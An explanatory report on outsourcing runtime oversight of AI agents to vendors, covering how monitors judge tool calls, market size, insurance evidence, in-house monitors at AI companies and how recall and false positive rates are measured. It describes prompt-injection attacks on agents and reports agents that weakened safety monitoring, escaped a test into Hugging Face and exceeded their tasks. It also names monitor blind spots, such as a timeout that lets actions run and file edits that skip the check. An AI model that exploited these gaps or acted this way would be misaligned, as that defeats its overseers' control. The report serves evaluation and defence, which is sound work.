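# Outsourcing the Runtime Oversight of AI Agents to External Vendors

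## What does it mean to buy the oversight of AI agents from a vendor?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other software. It has the same kind of language model at its core as a chatbot, but besides answering with text it can use tools to look up a customer record, send an email, run a command on a server or pay a bill. One such action, with its inputs, is a tool call. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for controlling these actions, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise third-quarter sales and email the report to the leadership team. The agent splits the request into two tool calls, a database query and an email, and makes both with access rights that the user has lent it.

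Runtime oversight means checking what an agent does while it works, with the power to stop it. Developers also test agents before release to find and fix failures, but tests cannot settle everything, because an agent plans as it goes and what it reads can change the plan. Microsoft's security researchers describe a finance agent that handles every message arriving in a company's invoice mailbox. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider sends an email that looks like an invoice but contains hidden instructions to search the company's files for sensitive information and email it to the attacker. The agent is allowed to search files and send email, and its code and access rights have not changed since the tests, so the theft would look like normal work unless something examined the search before it ran.

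A monitor does that examining. It is software, often an AI model, that judges a proposed action and returns a verdict of allow, block or pass to a person. The verdict takes effect at an enforcement point, the place in the software where the action either runs or stops. An organisation can write its own monitor or buy one. A hosted monitor runs on the seller's systems, and the customer's agents reach it over the network, so an outside company sees each action before it happens and helps decide whether it goes ahead.

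### One action, start to finish

Microsoft publishes the interface that connects outside monitors to Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, so we can follow an action in detail. Microsoft released a preview of the feature in September 2025 and scheduled general availability for June 2026. To switch it on, an administrator enters the vendor's web address on a settings page and ticks a box that permits data sharing. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio then contacts that address before any tool call by an agent that plans its own steps. The check does not apply to older "classic" agents.

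In the example that Microsoft gives to developers, a user asks the agent to email a customer. The agent asks which one, and the user names John Doe. The agent looks up the address with one tool and then plans to call another, which sends email. Before that call runs, Copilot Studio sends the vendor a bundle of data:

- the user's latest prompt and the recent chat history
- the output of the earlier address lookup
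- identifiers for the agent, the user and the user's organisation
- a description of the email tool and the inputs the agent wants to give it
- the agent's stated reason for choosing the tool, here that the user wants to notify a customer

The proposed inputs have John Doe's address in the "to" field and an address at evil.com in the blind-copy field. The monitor must reply with a true-or-false value for whether to block the action. It can add an explanation, which in this example is that the blind-copy field contains a noncompliant address. If the reply is "allow", the agent carries on and the user notices nothing. If it is "block", the agent stops and tells the user that their message is blocked. If the vendor doesn't answer within one second, Copilot Studio lets the action run by default.

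Three companies control different parts of this exchange. The vendor computes the verdict, but Microsoft's software enforces it, and Microsoft decides what the vendor sees. The interface makes some of the most useful context optional, including the chat history and earlier tool outputs. Without them, a monitor could not easily tell whether the user had asked for a blind copy. The agent's stated reason for a call is also optional, and it is weak evidence. Errico's specification treats the software that plans an agent's actions as possibly compromised, since any document the agent reads may have steered it, and a hijacked agent can give an innocent reason for a harmful call. The call's inputs are harder to disguise because the tool will run with them.

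Errico lists four places to put the check: a gateway on the connection between agents and tools, code inside the agent's own software, a hook in the operating system's kernel, and an attachment point that the platform's maker provides. Copilot Studio's interface is an example of the last kind.

### What happens inside the monitor

To the customer, the monitor is a web address that returns a verdict. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has described in unusual detail how its monitor, Watcher Live, works. Watcher Live checks coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which write software and run commands on a developer's machine. According to *Announcing Watcher Live*, each action can pass through three stages.

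Automatic rules first match the text of each command against known patterns, approving harmless ones such as reading a file and refusing those that should never run. When Apollo measured this inside its own company, the rules settled 55% of actions. The rest go to a fast, cheap language model, which errs on the side of escalating and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger, more expensive model for the final decision. Fewer than one action in 1,000 is blocked. An organisation whose agents do riskier or more unusual work should expect a different split.

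The checks are staged to reduce delay and cost. A coding agent makes hundreds of tool calls in a session, and Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a technical guide for teams, points out that the developer has to wait while a call is on hold. Running a large model on every call would be too slow.

Both models score the severity of an action from 1 to 10. Apollo defines severity as the loss of control that the action causes or reveals. Running tests scores 1, reading a password file that the task does not need scores 5, overwriting a shared code branch scores 7, and sending money without clear authorisation scores 9. The customer sets the threshold for blocking, which is 6 by default. Apollo chose scoring over a longer rulebook because the same command can be right or disastrous depending on the context. For example, installing a software package may be what the task requires, or it may download malicious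 code. The scores also account for what is likely to happen next. If a hijacked agent asks to read a password file, nothing has leaked yet, but Apollo sees no benefit in allowing the read.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

The monitors discussed so far are blocking monitors, which hold an action until they reach a verdict. A monitor can also review the record afterward. Apollo's product does both, and its guide calls the second kind "trailing" monitors. At intervals, they check a stretch of the session for patterns that no single action would show, such as an agent drifting off its task or declaring a job finished without checking. Since no action is waiting on them, they can use slower and more capable models. When they find a problem, they can alert the security team or insert a correction into the agent's instructions.

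The need to block a harm depends mostly on whether anyone can undo it. In Apollo's announcement, a security flaw in new code can wait for the normal code review, and an exaggerated research result can wait a few minutes, but private data must be stopped before it reaches the public internet because it is very hard to get back. Errico similarly argues, from the customer's side, that conventional security tools that analyse logs record an event only after it has happened, when an agent working at machine speed may have finished several more steps.

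The line between single actions and patterns is not always clear, though. Reading customer records may be fine, and so may emailing someone outside the company, but sending that email right after reading the records may be a data breach. Errico proposes that the blocking monitor keep the session's history so that it can catch the email as the agent sends it. The need for this history is also why vendors ask for so much of the conversation.

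### Four arrangements

"Buying oversight" covers at least four arrangements, and they differ in who runs the monitor and who can read what it sees.

The simplest arrangement is a monitor that runs in the vendor's cloud. Zenity, an agent security specialist, offers Copilot Studio customers one web address in the EU and one in the US, and receives the prompts, tool outputs, identifiers and proposed inputs described above. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS Integrates with Microsoft Copilot Studio for AI Security* describes a competing monitor that connects through the same interface. Watcher's hosted version runs partly on the developer's machine, where a small program intercepts the agent's actions. According to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*, this program connects to Apollo's cloud for grading and session history.

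A customer can instead run the vendor's software on its own systems. Apollo sells Watcher this way too, and Apollo Research's *Security* page states that a self-hosted copy sends no usage data to Apollo. By default, however, the copy sends prompts, agent output and tool results to grading models at OpenAI and Anthropic, under the customer's own accounts. Self-hosting therefore keeps this data from the monitoring vendor, but the model providers still receive it unless the customer also hosts the models.

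Sometimes the company that supplies the agent also supplies the monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several of its plans would send each tool call through an automated classifier, which looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) instead describes a gateway that compares each request with written rules. Staff can draft the rules in plain English, and the system converts them into a formal policy language. Microsoft sells its own monitor for Copilot Studio under the Defender brand, and since 1 July 2026 has required a separate Agent 365 licence for it.

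In the remaining arrangement, the vendor supplies analysts as well as software. Crone (2026), in *Expel now covers the full AI attack surface*, announced a service in which analysts at Expel, a security company, monitor a customer's use of AI and read both activity logs and the prompts sent to Claude. Cybanetix, a British firm, launched a similar service in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Cybanetix unveils Managed AI Service to secure users, models, and agents* reports that the service combines products from Noma, SentinelOne, Microsoft and Exabeam with an operations centre staffed day and night, and that it can respond to alerts in under 15 minutes. That is quick for human analysts but far too slow for approving individual tool calls, so in practice the software does any blocking and the analysts investigate afterwards.

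Real products mix these forms. Agent Security Index's *Prisma AIRS* entry records that since October 2026 Palo Alto Networks has described inspecting prompts through hooks that Anthropic builds into Claude Enterprise. In this arrangement, an outside vendor judges the prompts through an attachment point that the platform provides.

### The market at the end of 2026

Agent Security Index, an online directory that checks its entries against the makers' sites, listed 102 tools for securing agents on 20 November 2026. Its *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) had counted 83 four weeks earlier.

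| Category | 24 October | 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime security and posture | 12 | 23 |
| Prompt-injection firewalls and guardrails | 16 | 17 |
| Gateways and scanners for tool connections | 14 | 17 |
| Attack testing and evaluation | 14 | 16 |
| Agent identity and authorisation | 15 | 16 |
| Audit and observability | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 83 | 102 |

Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* page almost doubled in a month, reaching 24 entries by 23 November, 21 of them commercial products or cloud services with no open-source edition. The market is unlikely to have grown that fast. The directory is young, and much of the rise is probably its editors adding products that already existed. The count is also a rough measure of runtime oversight products. The category is broad enough to include Deckard, which finds unregistered agents on a company's systems but cannot block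 anything, while some guardrail products that screen tool calls are listed in another category.

The sellers include young specialists such as Zenity, Noma Security and Operant AI, and large security companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Agent Security Index's *AI agent runtime security platforms in 2026* advises buyers to choose by where their agents run, since a product for coding tools on laptops may do little for agents inside a cloud application. Prices are hard to compare because many are not public. In October, 38 of the 62 tools that were not purely open source had no public price on record. Ownership is also shifting, with 28 of the 102 tools in November either acquired or part of a larger company.

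The research firm Gartner calls such products "guardian agents". Gartner (2025) forecast that they would take 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030, and it published its first market guide to them in early 2026. According to a summary in The Hacker News (2026), the guide requires a product to let the customer trace what agents do, keep evaluating whether they remain secure and compliant, and inspect and enforce at runtime. Only the last of these is runtime oversight in the strict sense, so forecasts for the category are weak evidence of how many companies let an outsider stop their agents.

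### What passes to the vendor

The customer leaves much of the judgement to the vendor. Watcher's customers can set thresholds, write rules and edit the models' instructions, but Apollo wrote the scale and picks the default models. Those defaults can change. The launch announcement named GPT-5.6 Luna as the cheap model, and the documentation now lists GPT-6 Luna. A customer that accepts the defaults may therefore get different verdicts on the same action without changing anything.

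Buying oversight also means sending data to the vendor. According to Apollo's security page, a recorded session contains the full conversation and the result of every tool call, which can include source code, file contents and any secrets the agent came across. Microsoft warns Copilot Studio customers that an outside provider may process and store their data in another region, and leaves them to check the provider's terms.

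Whether the vendor needs the customer's credentials depends on the design. A vendor that answers Copilot Studio's requests needs no password to the customer's email system, because it only returns a verdict. The Agent Security Index describes a different design, a proxy from Obsidian Security that sits between the agent and its tools and keeps an application's access token out of the agent's software. This protects the token from a hijacked agent, but presumably the proxy, or something behind it, holds the token instead.

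The vendor's product can also halt work. A single wrong "block" stops one email, but the kill switch CrowdStrike added to its product in November 2026 can cut off all access to chosen AI models and providers.

Companies have given outsiders this kind of access before. A managed security service provider (MSSP) runs security monitoring or defence for other organisations. In a typical service, such as the one Cybanetix (2025) offers to British public bodies, the provider connects the customer's logs, sets up detection rules, monitors around the clock and can contain suspicious activity automatically. Customers now ask these providers to secure their AI tools too, according to Channel Insider's *Exabeam Adds AI Agent Security Capabilities in Platform*, so part of the new market is an extension of this existing service.

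Managed security service providers (MSSPs) are the closest precedent for access and trust, since they too can see deep into a customer's systems and shut parts of them down. They are a weaker precedent for timing, because an MSSP works largely from records of past events, and the customer's staff don't have to wait for its analysts. A hosted monitor that blocks actions makes the agent wait for its answer before each one, including the harmless actions, which are nearly all of them.

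## Why buy agent monitoring, and what do the AI companies keep in-house?

Vendors' arguments for letting an outsider monitor and stop a company's AI agents come largely from the older managed security business, as does most of the evidence for them.

### The case for buying

The reason sellers give most readily for buying monitoring is expertise. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, Alspach (2026) asked executives at security firms about a run of incidents in which agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies went beyond their assigned tasks. The sellers' argument is that if companies with sophisticated safety teams cannot keep their agents within bounds, an ordinary business without such a team will struggle. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security added that customers can't expect AI companies to police themselves in a way that suits every organisation,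 because organisations tolerate different amounts of risk. These executives sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. Alspach also reports that many of the incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, some with safeguards deliberately reduced. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent that processes invoices will misbehave.

A provider with many customers can also use what it learns from one to protect the others. At-Bay, an insurer that also sells security monitoring, describes doing this for email in its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026). Its analysts review suspicious messages by hand, write a detection rule for any new tactic, and deploy the rule to every customer. The same approach should work for prompt injection, since one malicious invoice template can reach the agents of many companies. It helps less with an agent's own mistakes,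 which depend on one company's systems and tasks.

Another reason to buy monitoring is to cover nights and weekends. At-Bay found that two-thirds of the 2025 attacks by Akira, a ransomware group, fell outside business hours. In one case, attackers using stolen login details began probing 126 machines at 2:10 a.m. At-Bay's analysts noticed within 10 minutes and had contained the attack within 15. Few small companies could have staff on duty at that hour. But a software monitor runs all night whoever owns it, so for AI agents this argument is about staffing the human role of deciding on actions the monitor refers for review.

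Sharing that staff should make the service cheaper. *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding Information Security Oursourcing Market*, an early economic analysis, quotes the provider Counterpane as charging $40,000 to $150,000 a year for monitoring that would cost a customer $1 million to $1.2 million to do itself. Counterpane put its price at 4 to 10% of the in-house cost, although its dollar figures work out to as much as 15%. According to the analysis, a customer must also add the cost of negotiating the contract and settling who bears which losses. The comparison assumes that the customer would otherwise hire analysts. A company that wants only an automated check on its agents would spend much less doing it in-house, so it would have less to save by outsourcing.

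Another argument for buying is that an outside vendor has no deadline that depends on the agent's work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that OpenAI gave the approval of risky actions to a separate agent because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval step as an obstacle. Users feel a similar pressure. Anthropic found that people using Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. But a firm can separate these roles without a vendor. OpenAI did it with a second model inside the company, and a firm with its own security team can also assign the oversight to different people. The argument is strongest for a firm where the engineers who run the agents would also run the monitor.

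Finally, a monitor is harder for a customer's agents to change if it runs on a vendor's machines and the agents have no credentials for them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News. Hosting the monitor with a vendor protects its judgments more than its ability to block actions, because the software that does the blocking and the settings page usually stay on the customer's side. A customer could get much of the same protection by running its own monitor under accounts that its agents cannot use.

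### What insurance claims show about outsourced detection

The closest test of these arguments comes from managed detection and response (MDR), a service in which a provider's analysts watch a customer's computers around the clock and act on what they find. Insurers can see which policyholders buy MDR and what claims they later file.

At-Bay drew on claims data from more than 100,000 policy years (one policy year is one customer insured for one year). Akira caused over 40% of the ransomware claims in 2025. Sixty percent of its victims already had a leading endpoint detection and response (EDR) tool, which records activity on each computer so that staff can investigate and respond. The only victims who avoided full encryption of their files had both EDR and managed detection and response (MDR). None of the customers of At-Bay's own MDR service filed an Akira claim.

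This fits the view that a detection tool needs somebody watching it, but it doesn't show how much the watching helps. Some victims with MDR may have had their files encrypted anyway. The absence of claims from At-Bay's MDR customers means little unless we know how many of them were exposed, and 86% of Akira's attacks hit companies with a device from one manufacturer, SonicWall. At-Bay also has mixed incentives, since it profits from selling MDR but, as an insurer, pays when the service fails.

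*Quantifying ROI* gives a more detailed comparison, based on a survey that the research firm Vanson Bourne carried out in late 2024 for Sophos, a security company that sells MDR. The survey covered 232 organisations with 50 to 3,000 employees, which had made 282 insurance claims after cyberattacks, and grouped them by the protection in place at the time. Endpoint protection is basic software that blocks malicious programs on each computer, and XDR extends EDR beyond the individual computer.

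| Protection | Organisations | Claims | Median claim | Recovered within a week | Predicted recovery from ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint protection only | 63 | 83 | $3 million | 18% | 40 days |
| EDR or XDR, without MDR | 109 | 129 | $500,000 | 27% | 55 days |
| MDR | 60 | 70 | $75,000 | 47% | 3 days |

The median MDR claim was therefore 97.5% lower than the median claim with endpoint protection alone. This difference does not measure what a company would save by buying MDR. Every organisation in the table had suffered an attack and made a claim, so the data cannot show whether MDR prevents attacks. The difference may also overstate how much MDR reduces the cost of an attack, because MDR customers may notice and claim for small incidents that other companies miss, which would lower their median claim without reducing anyone's losses.

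There is also a selection effect. Companies that pay for MDR may be the careful ones, with better backups and rehearsed recovery plans, and might have recovered quickly without it. Vanson Bourne's statistical models adjusted for industry, size, type of insurance, claim status and security level at the time of the attack. That should remove part of the effect, but a survey answer is a rough measure of how careful a company is. In the middle row of the table, companies with EDR or XDR claimed a sixth as much as those with basic protection, yet their predicted recovery took longer. Adam suggests that some of them tried to fix the damage themselves and called for expert help too late, but the groups may also have differed in ways the models missed.

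Sophos paid for the survey, which *The impact of cybersecurity products and services on cyber insurance claims* (Vanson Bourne, 2025) describes as research for Sophos's content and a way to engage the insurance industry. Vanson Bourne lists 400 interviews, so some of the organisations interviewed presumably had no claim to report. Knowing how many of those used MDR would help show whether the service prevents claims.

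Dark Reading's *Insurers Use Claims Data to Recommend Cybersecurity Technologies* reports that Coalition, another insurer, gives premium credits to businesses with an MDR provider. In Coalition's data, those businesses halved their median response time to an incident. Coalition gives no such credit for an EDR tool that nobody manages. An insurer loses money if it gives discounts for something that isn't linked to lower risk, so this is better evidence than a seller's survey. But the discount would pay off for Coalition even if MDR did nothing, as long as the companies buying it were more careful to begin with.

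All three sources suggest that MDR probably helps companies that would otherwise leave their alerts unread, but none of them isolates the size of the benefit. To measure it, a researcher would need to follow similar companies before and after some of them bought the service, and count attacks as well as claims.

Evidence about MDR applies less well to agent monitoring, because MDR analysts do not have to approve each action before it happens. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives direct evidence that automated checks can beat the alternative most users have, which is reviewing permission requests themselves. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among the permission requests in a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early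 on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had no code of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers may do somewhat better on real projects. The experiment supports having a monitor, but it gives no reason to prefer an outside vendor, because auto mode is Anthropic's own.

### The case for building

An organisation knows things about its own systems that a vendor has to be told, and this knowledge can make a monitor more effective. Apollo Research spent two weeks testing the monitor in Anthropic's auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by giving it more context about the environment. The monitor now checks, for example, whether the destination for a piece of code is public or private, since the same upload can be routine in one case and a leak in the other. Its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks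 that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, it caught about half of those it had previously missed, but began to miss about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic stresses that the attacks were deliberately hard, so the 7% should not be taken as the miss rate in ordinary use.

A customer can send a vendor the same kind of context, but it has to collect the information, keep it current and accept that each addition reveals more about its systems to an outsider.

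Whoever builds the agent's environment can also reduce the number of actions the monitor has to judge. OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands without touching anything else. Its monitor, Auto-review, judges only requests to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A vendor has to work with whatever boundaries its customer has set, and if there are none, it has far more actions to judge.

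Confidentiality is a second reason to build monitoring in-house. A hosted service creates another store of sensitive logs that attackers could breach. Vendors recognise this concern, and Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) presents self-hosting as an answer to it. AI companies have more to protect than most because their agents work on unreleased models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A vendor that saw every action of the agents working on unreleased models would see a good deal of this material.

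Companies that build their own monitor also control when it changes, while customers of a hosted monitor largely leave that to the vendor. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation points to the monitor's full policy, which OpenAI publishes with the Codex source code. Enterprises and individual users can customise the policy, so a company can read the rules and decide when to change them, although it still depends on OpenAI for the model that applies them. Wieczorek's remark about differing tolerance for risk supports this kind of control at least as well as it supports buying.

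None of this is much use to a company with a few agents and nobody to maintain a monitor. But the coding agents it buys may come with a monitor. In that case, the company that supplies the agent also judges its actions, which is the arrangement Wieczorek distrusts.

### What the AI companies do

Anthropic and OpenAI build their own monitors and use them on their own staff's agents. Anthropic's auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code inside the company. Anthropic describes one session in which the agent tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand running units of software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. At OpenAI, sessions with Auto-review account for most of the text that the Codex desktop app processes. In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic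 cases in which an agent did something harmful that the user had not intended. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security or defend against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

The companies also review records of their agents' work afterward. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls this offline monitoring. An AI monitor flags suspicious activity in the records, and human reviewers decide what to do about it. To test the monitor, the companies write synthetic attacks, which are records containing the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do, and check whether it flags them.

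GovAI concluded that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of these systems from what the companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag a synthetic attack, but later filters can discard a flagged record before any person sees it, and Anthropic doesn't report how often that happens. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees had flagged independently, but if employees notice only the obvious cases, this doesn't show whether the monitor catches subtler ones. As far as GovAI knew, no other company had published anything about its offline monitoring.

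GovAI asks companies to report what share of their models' output they monitor, how many synthetic attacks reach human reviewers, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It also asks them to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because the other figures are of little use otherwise. Detection can be slow, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

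Outsiders have begun to get access to information that published figures don't provide. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could make one highly robust against efforts to stop it.

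The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and each could redact or anonymise that information. METR noted redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and that its need for good working relationships affected how it ran the exercise. Readers can therefore trust the report's main conclusions more than they can assume it is complete.

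Apollo Research has tested these monitors, starting with auto mode and running a similar exercise on Auto-review in September 2026. OpenAI is working with Apollo to fix the weaknesses Apollo found in Auto-review. Apollo also sells Watcher, which competes with the monitors it tests. Apollo now intends to concentrate on "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders work inside an AI company with employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses risks that arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment, which an outsider can hardly check by testing the model alone.

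Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed writing embedded evaluation into law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and governing the pace of frontier development. Anthropic had already committed to embedded evaluators in September and announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture that month. In October, it began giving a METR team access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six-member team has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

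### Inspecting a monitor and operating one

These outsiders study models, records and procedures, talk to staff and report what they find, but nobody has announced that METR, Apollo or Accenture will judge the actions of Anthropic's or OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the safety of the company's models "remains our responsibility", and that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it.

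Operating a monitor is a different job from inspection. An operator needs a continuous feed of the agents' actions, must answer in about a second, and can stop work by answering wrongly or not at all. An inspector can take weeks over a sample of records, and the agents carry on under the same checks if it stays away for a month. An inspector can also see things that an operator normally cannot. A vendor that receives only proposed actions can't run the models involved in a serious incident, interview staff or search the training data for similar behaviour, all of which METR wants to do when it investigates one, according to The Decoder.

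The example of the AI companies is therefore weaker evidence against buying than it may look, because they have the experts, build the agents and have unusually valuable secrets to protect. Most businesses have no such experts and build few agents themselves, so a bought monitor may well be better than the one they would otherwise build or neglect to build. They can also adopt the AI companies' habit of having someone other than the operator inspect the monitor. This is harder to arrange when the operator is a vendor. Anthropic can give METR access to its own systems, but a customer needs the vendor's consent to bring in an inspector.

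## How can a customer tell whether a bought monitor works?

A customer can test a hosted monitor remotely by submitting actions for which the customer already knows the right verdict and counting the monitor's mistakes.

### Recall, false positive rate and precision

A monitor can fail by allowing a harmful action or by blocking a harmless one. Recall is the share of harmful actions that it blocks, and the miss rate is the share that it allows. If an agent attempts 20 harmful actions and the monitor blocks 18, recall is 90% and the miss rate is 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks. If it also blocks 5 of 1,000 harmless actions, that rate is 0.5%. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were harmful, which in this example is 18 of 23, or 78%.

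A monitor can usually catch more harmful actions by blocking more, but it then also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for a two-stage monitor. The fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of a set of real harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first flags, cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. A customer therefore learns very little from a vendor that quotes only one of the two rates.

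### The published test of Watcher Live

Apollo Research has published both rates for Watcher Live and described how it measured them. It took recordings of real coding sessions, some of them its own, and used an automated process to insert failures of a chosen type and severity. The test set has 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions, with severities from 1 to 10. Apollo reports results for the default setting and for a cheaper one called Lite.

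| | Default | Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on high-severity actions (8–10) | 92.9% | 88.4% |
| Benign actions (1–3) blocked | none | under 1% |
| Added cost | 3–5% | 1–3% |
| Added delay | 6–8% | 8–12% |

The cost and delay figures are percentages added to the cost and duration of the agent's own sessions, and they come from a separate set of 7,500 tool calls in Apollo's recent work. The default setting caught everything at severities 9 and 10, so all its high-severity misses were at 8. Apollo's examples of severity 8 include an agent that creates an unmonitored helper agent with broad permissions. Neither accuracy figure covers severities 4 to 7, where the right answer depends on how cautious the customer wants to be.

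Inserting failures into real sessions lets a vendor test a monitor on harms that are too rare to collect in quantity, and it makes the task more realistic than short artificial sessions would. The test is good evidence that Watcher Live can recognise the failures Apollo had in mind, but weaker evidence that it can recognise failures Apollo didn't think of, or that it would work for a customer whose agents do something other than write software.

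The score is also probably a little too high. Apollo chose the models, the context and the blocking thresholds by trying combinations on its own evaluations, so the settings may fit those cases better than new ones. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on another action monitor, uses the term "self-refereeing" for tests written by the people who built the product, because such tests tend to reflect the product's strengths. AI models labelled cases at scale, and Apollo checked them against just over 100 attack steps that a researcher had scored by hand. If those models and the monitor make the same mistakes, the test will not reveal them.

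The monitor blocked no benign calls in the test, but even if all 1,965 calls had been benign, a test of that size could only rule out false positive rates above about 0.15%. The block rate in day-to-day use, under 1 action in 1,000, is more informative. It includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so the false positive rate in that traffic must be below about 0.1%.

### What the rates mean in a day's work

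Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, 10 of which are harmful. With 92.9% recall, the monitor blocks about 9 of the 10. The number of harmless calls it blocks depends on its false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8.5% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 48% |

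If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless actions, fewer than 2% of its blocks are right, because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones. For half of its blocks to be right, it could wrongly block only about one harmless action in 11,000.

How much false positives matter depends on what happens after a block. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way, so Anthropic counts a false positive as a single retry. If a person instead spends two minutes reviewing each block, 500 blocks take nearly 17 hours. When 98% of alerts are false, the reviewer is also likely to start approving the blocked actions by habit, as users of coding agents do with permission requests.

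Precision measured in a test does not carry over to real use, because test sets usually contain far more attacks than ordinary traffic does. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* reports that a filter from the company Deepset caught every email containing injected instructions, with a precision of 64%. Its precision would be much lower in an ordinary inbox, where almost every email is harmless. A customer should calculate precision using the recall and false positive rate from a test and its own estimate of how often harmful actions occur.

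### One monitor, five miss rates

Recall also depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's auto mode is a useful example because several groups have tested it with different kinds of harmful action.

| Test of auto mode | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research: synthetic attacks, after Anthropic's fixes | 7% |
| Anthropic: 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers | 11% |
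| Anthropic: 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues: 142 unauthorised actions after ambiguous requests | 81% |

Anthropic changed auto mode between some of these tests, but most of the spread in results probably comes from differences between the test cases. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those actions came from its employees' real sessions. There were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode had identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

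The 81% comes from an independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the agent routine tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job for ticket 4812", in an environment where similar-looking jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and the user had not authorised 142 of them. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 and blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate actions. The researchers stress that the 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

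They also found that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the monitor's AI model. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project folder without running the model, since developers can review and undo them later. When the usual command for a job was missing, the agent sometimes edited the underlying data file instead, with the same effect. A vendor that measures recall only on the actions its monitor judges would leave these misses out. So customers should ask which actions skip the monitor and include some in their own tests.

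### Independent comparisons

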